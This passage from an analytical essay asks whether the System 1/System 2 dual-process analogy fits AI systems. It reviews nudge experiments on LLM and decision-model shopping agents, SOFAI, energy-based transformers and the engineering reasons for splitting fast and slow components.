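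Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested this with 3,600 shopping agents built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either off or set to high. Each agent visited a simulated grocery store and chose one of two products in each of six categories, which gave 21,600 choices. A third of the agents saw a neutral store, a third saw a store with one product in each pair already selected, and a third saw one product in each pair labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent unaffected by the nudges would pick the promoted one half the time.

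*Nudging Decision Models*, by some of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with three decision models: Jev, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1. Each model completed 600 shopping trips, 200 for each version of the store. In the neutral store, the models chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time.

| Agent | Kept the preselected product | Followed the satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
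| Six LLMs, reasoning off | 92% | 96% |
| Six LLMs, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 99.4% | 96% |

For the LLMs, both parts of the prediction held on average. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the preselected product and raised the odds of following the label by about 70%. But the effects varied widely between models. Reasoning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of keeping the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which is close to chance, while GPT-5.4 followed the label no more often with reasoning than without it.

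The decision models also seem to fit the theory. They choose without writing reasoning, and all three responded more to the automatic nudge than to the reflective one. *Nudging Decision Models* presents this as a System 1 pattern and contrasts it with the behaviour of the LLM agents that used high reasoning.

Halimeh and colleagues also treated LLMs with reasoning turned off as the counterpart of System 1, but these agents followed the label more often than they kept the preselected product, the opposite of the other agents matched to System 1. On average, the reflective nudge was already stronger without reasoning, which conflicts with the paper's claim that reasoning shifts agents from being affected mainly by automatic nudges towards reflective ones. The two experiments used slightly different instructions and software, so a direct test would need to run both kinds of agent under the same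 conditions.

Most of these results may have a simpler explanation. The satisfaction label gives a reason to choose a product, whereas preselection is not evidence of its quality. An agent that weighs evidence more carefully should therefore follow the label more and the preselection less, whether or not it has two kinds of thinking. The decision models may also have kept preselected products because they chose something to click at each step, and with a product already selected they could go straight to the next category. Requiring a click to confirm the preselected product would test this.

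People don't show the predicted pattern very clearly either. In the human experiment that both studies adapted, the two nudges worked, but how much participants liked effortful thinking made only a weak and inconsistent difference. Switching reasoning on in an agent had a stronger and more consistent effect, though Halimeh and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the same as comparing people with different habits of thought. Still, it is odd to explain the agents' behaviour by a tendency that humans show more weakly.

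Whether or not the analogy holds, ordinary features of a web page had a large effect on what these agents bought, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce this effect.

### What defenders of the analogy claim

Most researchers who use the terms make modest claims for them. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* explains that SOFAI simulates how two ways of making decisions interact, rather than copying the brain's physiology, in the hope of outperforming either one alone and reproducing some human behaviour, such as learning a skill. Its developers don't assume that slow solvers are better than fast ones. This is a reasonable defence of the terms, since SOFAI's growing use of its fast solver resembles the effect of practice.

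Halimeh and colleagues claim that models with reasoning off and on resemble System 1 and System 2 in observable behaviour, not in the underlying computation. They tested this by having their models count letters in words, a task they took to require System 2. Accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with high reasoning. This shows that reasoning helps with counting, but not that a model without it behaves like human intuition in other ways. The parallel has to hold on each new task, and the nudge experiments only partly support it.

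Roitman uses the terms to sort models by whether they answer in one pass or several, and cites psychologists' criticisms as a reason not to take the terms literally. They work well enough for sorting models, but a metaphor can lead to stronger conclusions than its author intends. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) calls its own use of the terms metaphorical, but it also describes AI's errors as amplified human biases and concludes that human reasoning must govern "intuitive AI". There may be good reasons for human oversight, but the metaphor doesn't provide one.

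Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, offer the most explicit defence. Their models give every candidate answer a score, called its energy, that is lower when the answer fits the input better. The model starts from a random answer and adjusts it step by step to lower the energy, so it can use more computation on a harder problem. They define "System 2 Thinking" as the average proportional gain from such extra computation:

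$$\text{average over problems of}\;\; \frac{P_{\text{more}} - P_{\text{least}}}{P_{\text{least}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{least}}$ is the model's performance on a problem with the least computation that gives a valid answer, and $P_{\text{more}}$ is its performance with more. If extra computation raises performance from 40% to 50%, the gain is 0.25.

Gladstone and colleagues accept that human thinking is far richer than this. They want an umbrella term to replace "inference-time compute", "test-time compute" and similar phrases, and they compare that term to "learning", which computer scientists use even for a program that only stores examples and looks up the nearest one. Few people now object to that use.

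The comparison is fair, and anyone can measure whether a program meets the definition. But the definition doesn't depend on psychology, because it applies to any program that improves with more computation, including a chess program that searches more moves. "Learning" has also had decades to lose its human associations in computer science, whereas "System 2" is popular largely because it still has them.

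### Which design choices need the psychology?

Designers have good reasons to separate fast and slow components even without dual-process theory. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot models, justifies the separation by the need to combine deep reasoning with real-time control. Roboticists built layered machines for the same reason decades earlier. *LeVERB* adds that training the motor policy separately avoids the heavy computation of rendering images.

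The principle that a computation should be worth its cost already explains why an agent should call its slow component only some of the time. Roitman's case for decision models likewise rests on arithmetic. Suppose a program needs the probability that an LLM would call an email spam, and estimates it by asking repeatedly. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with 95% confidence, it needs up to

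$$N = \frac{0.96}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers, or about 97 for a margin of 10 percentage points and 9,604 for a margin of one. A decision model returns a probability in one pass. The calculation exaggerates the difference, because software with access to an LLM's token probabilities can often read off the chance of "yes" directly. But this is an argument about computing costs, and System 1 plays no part in it.

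Other design choices can be justified by both psychology and engineering. SOFAI's developers cite brain-imaging research in support of a separate metacognitive module, but they also want to add and remove solvers without changing the others, which is a sufficient reason by itself. Expert Iteration resembles human practice, but AlphaGo Zero's developers used almost the same loop without drawing that comparison. Qian and colleagues took the idea for SOMA from human metacognition, but their rule for adding up evidence comes from a 1954 statistical test for detecting lasting changes, and earlier systems had already used a second model to stop unnecessary reasoning.

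A few design choices come from psychology. The slow solver in SOFAI's navigation task is based on a model of how people choose, including when they choose irrationally. SOFAI doesn't depend on this model, since its planning version uses conventional planners. Psychology contributed more to the nudge experiments, supplying the shopping scenario, the two kinds of influence and a prediction that could have proved wrong. Measuring only how often agents completed their shopping would not have revealed the effect.

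The clearest case is Bengio's idea of giving machines a bottleneck like that of conscious thought, which copies a human limitation. The idea doesn't follow from layered control or the need to limit computation, and an engineer concerned only with capacity would widen the bottleneck. Researchers could test the idea by training two networks that differ only in whether they have the bottleneck, then comparing how well each handles unfamiliar causes and effects.
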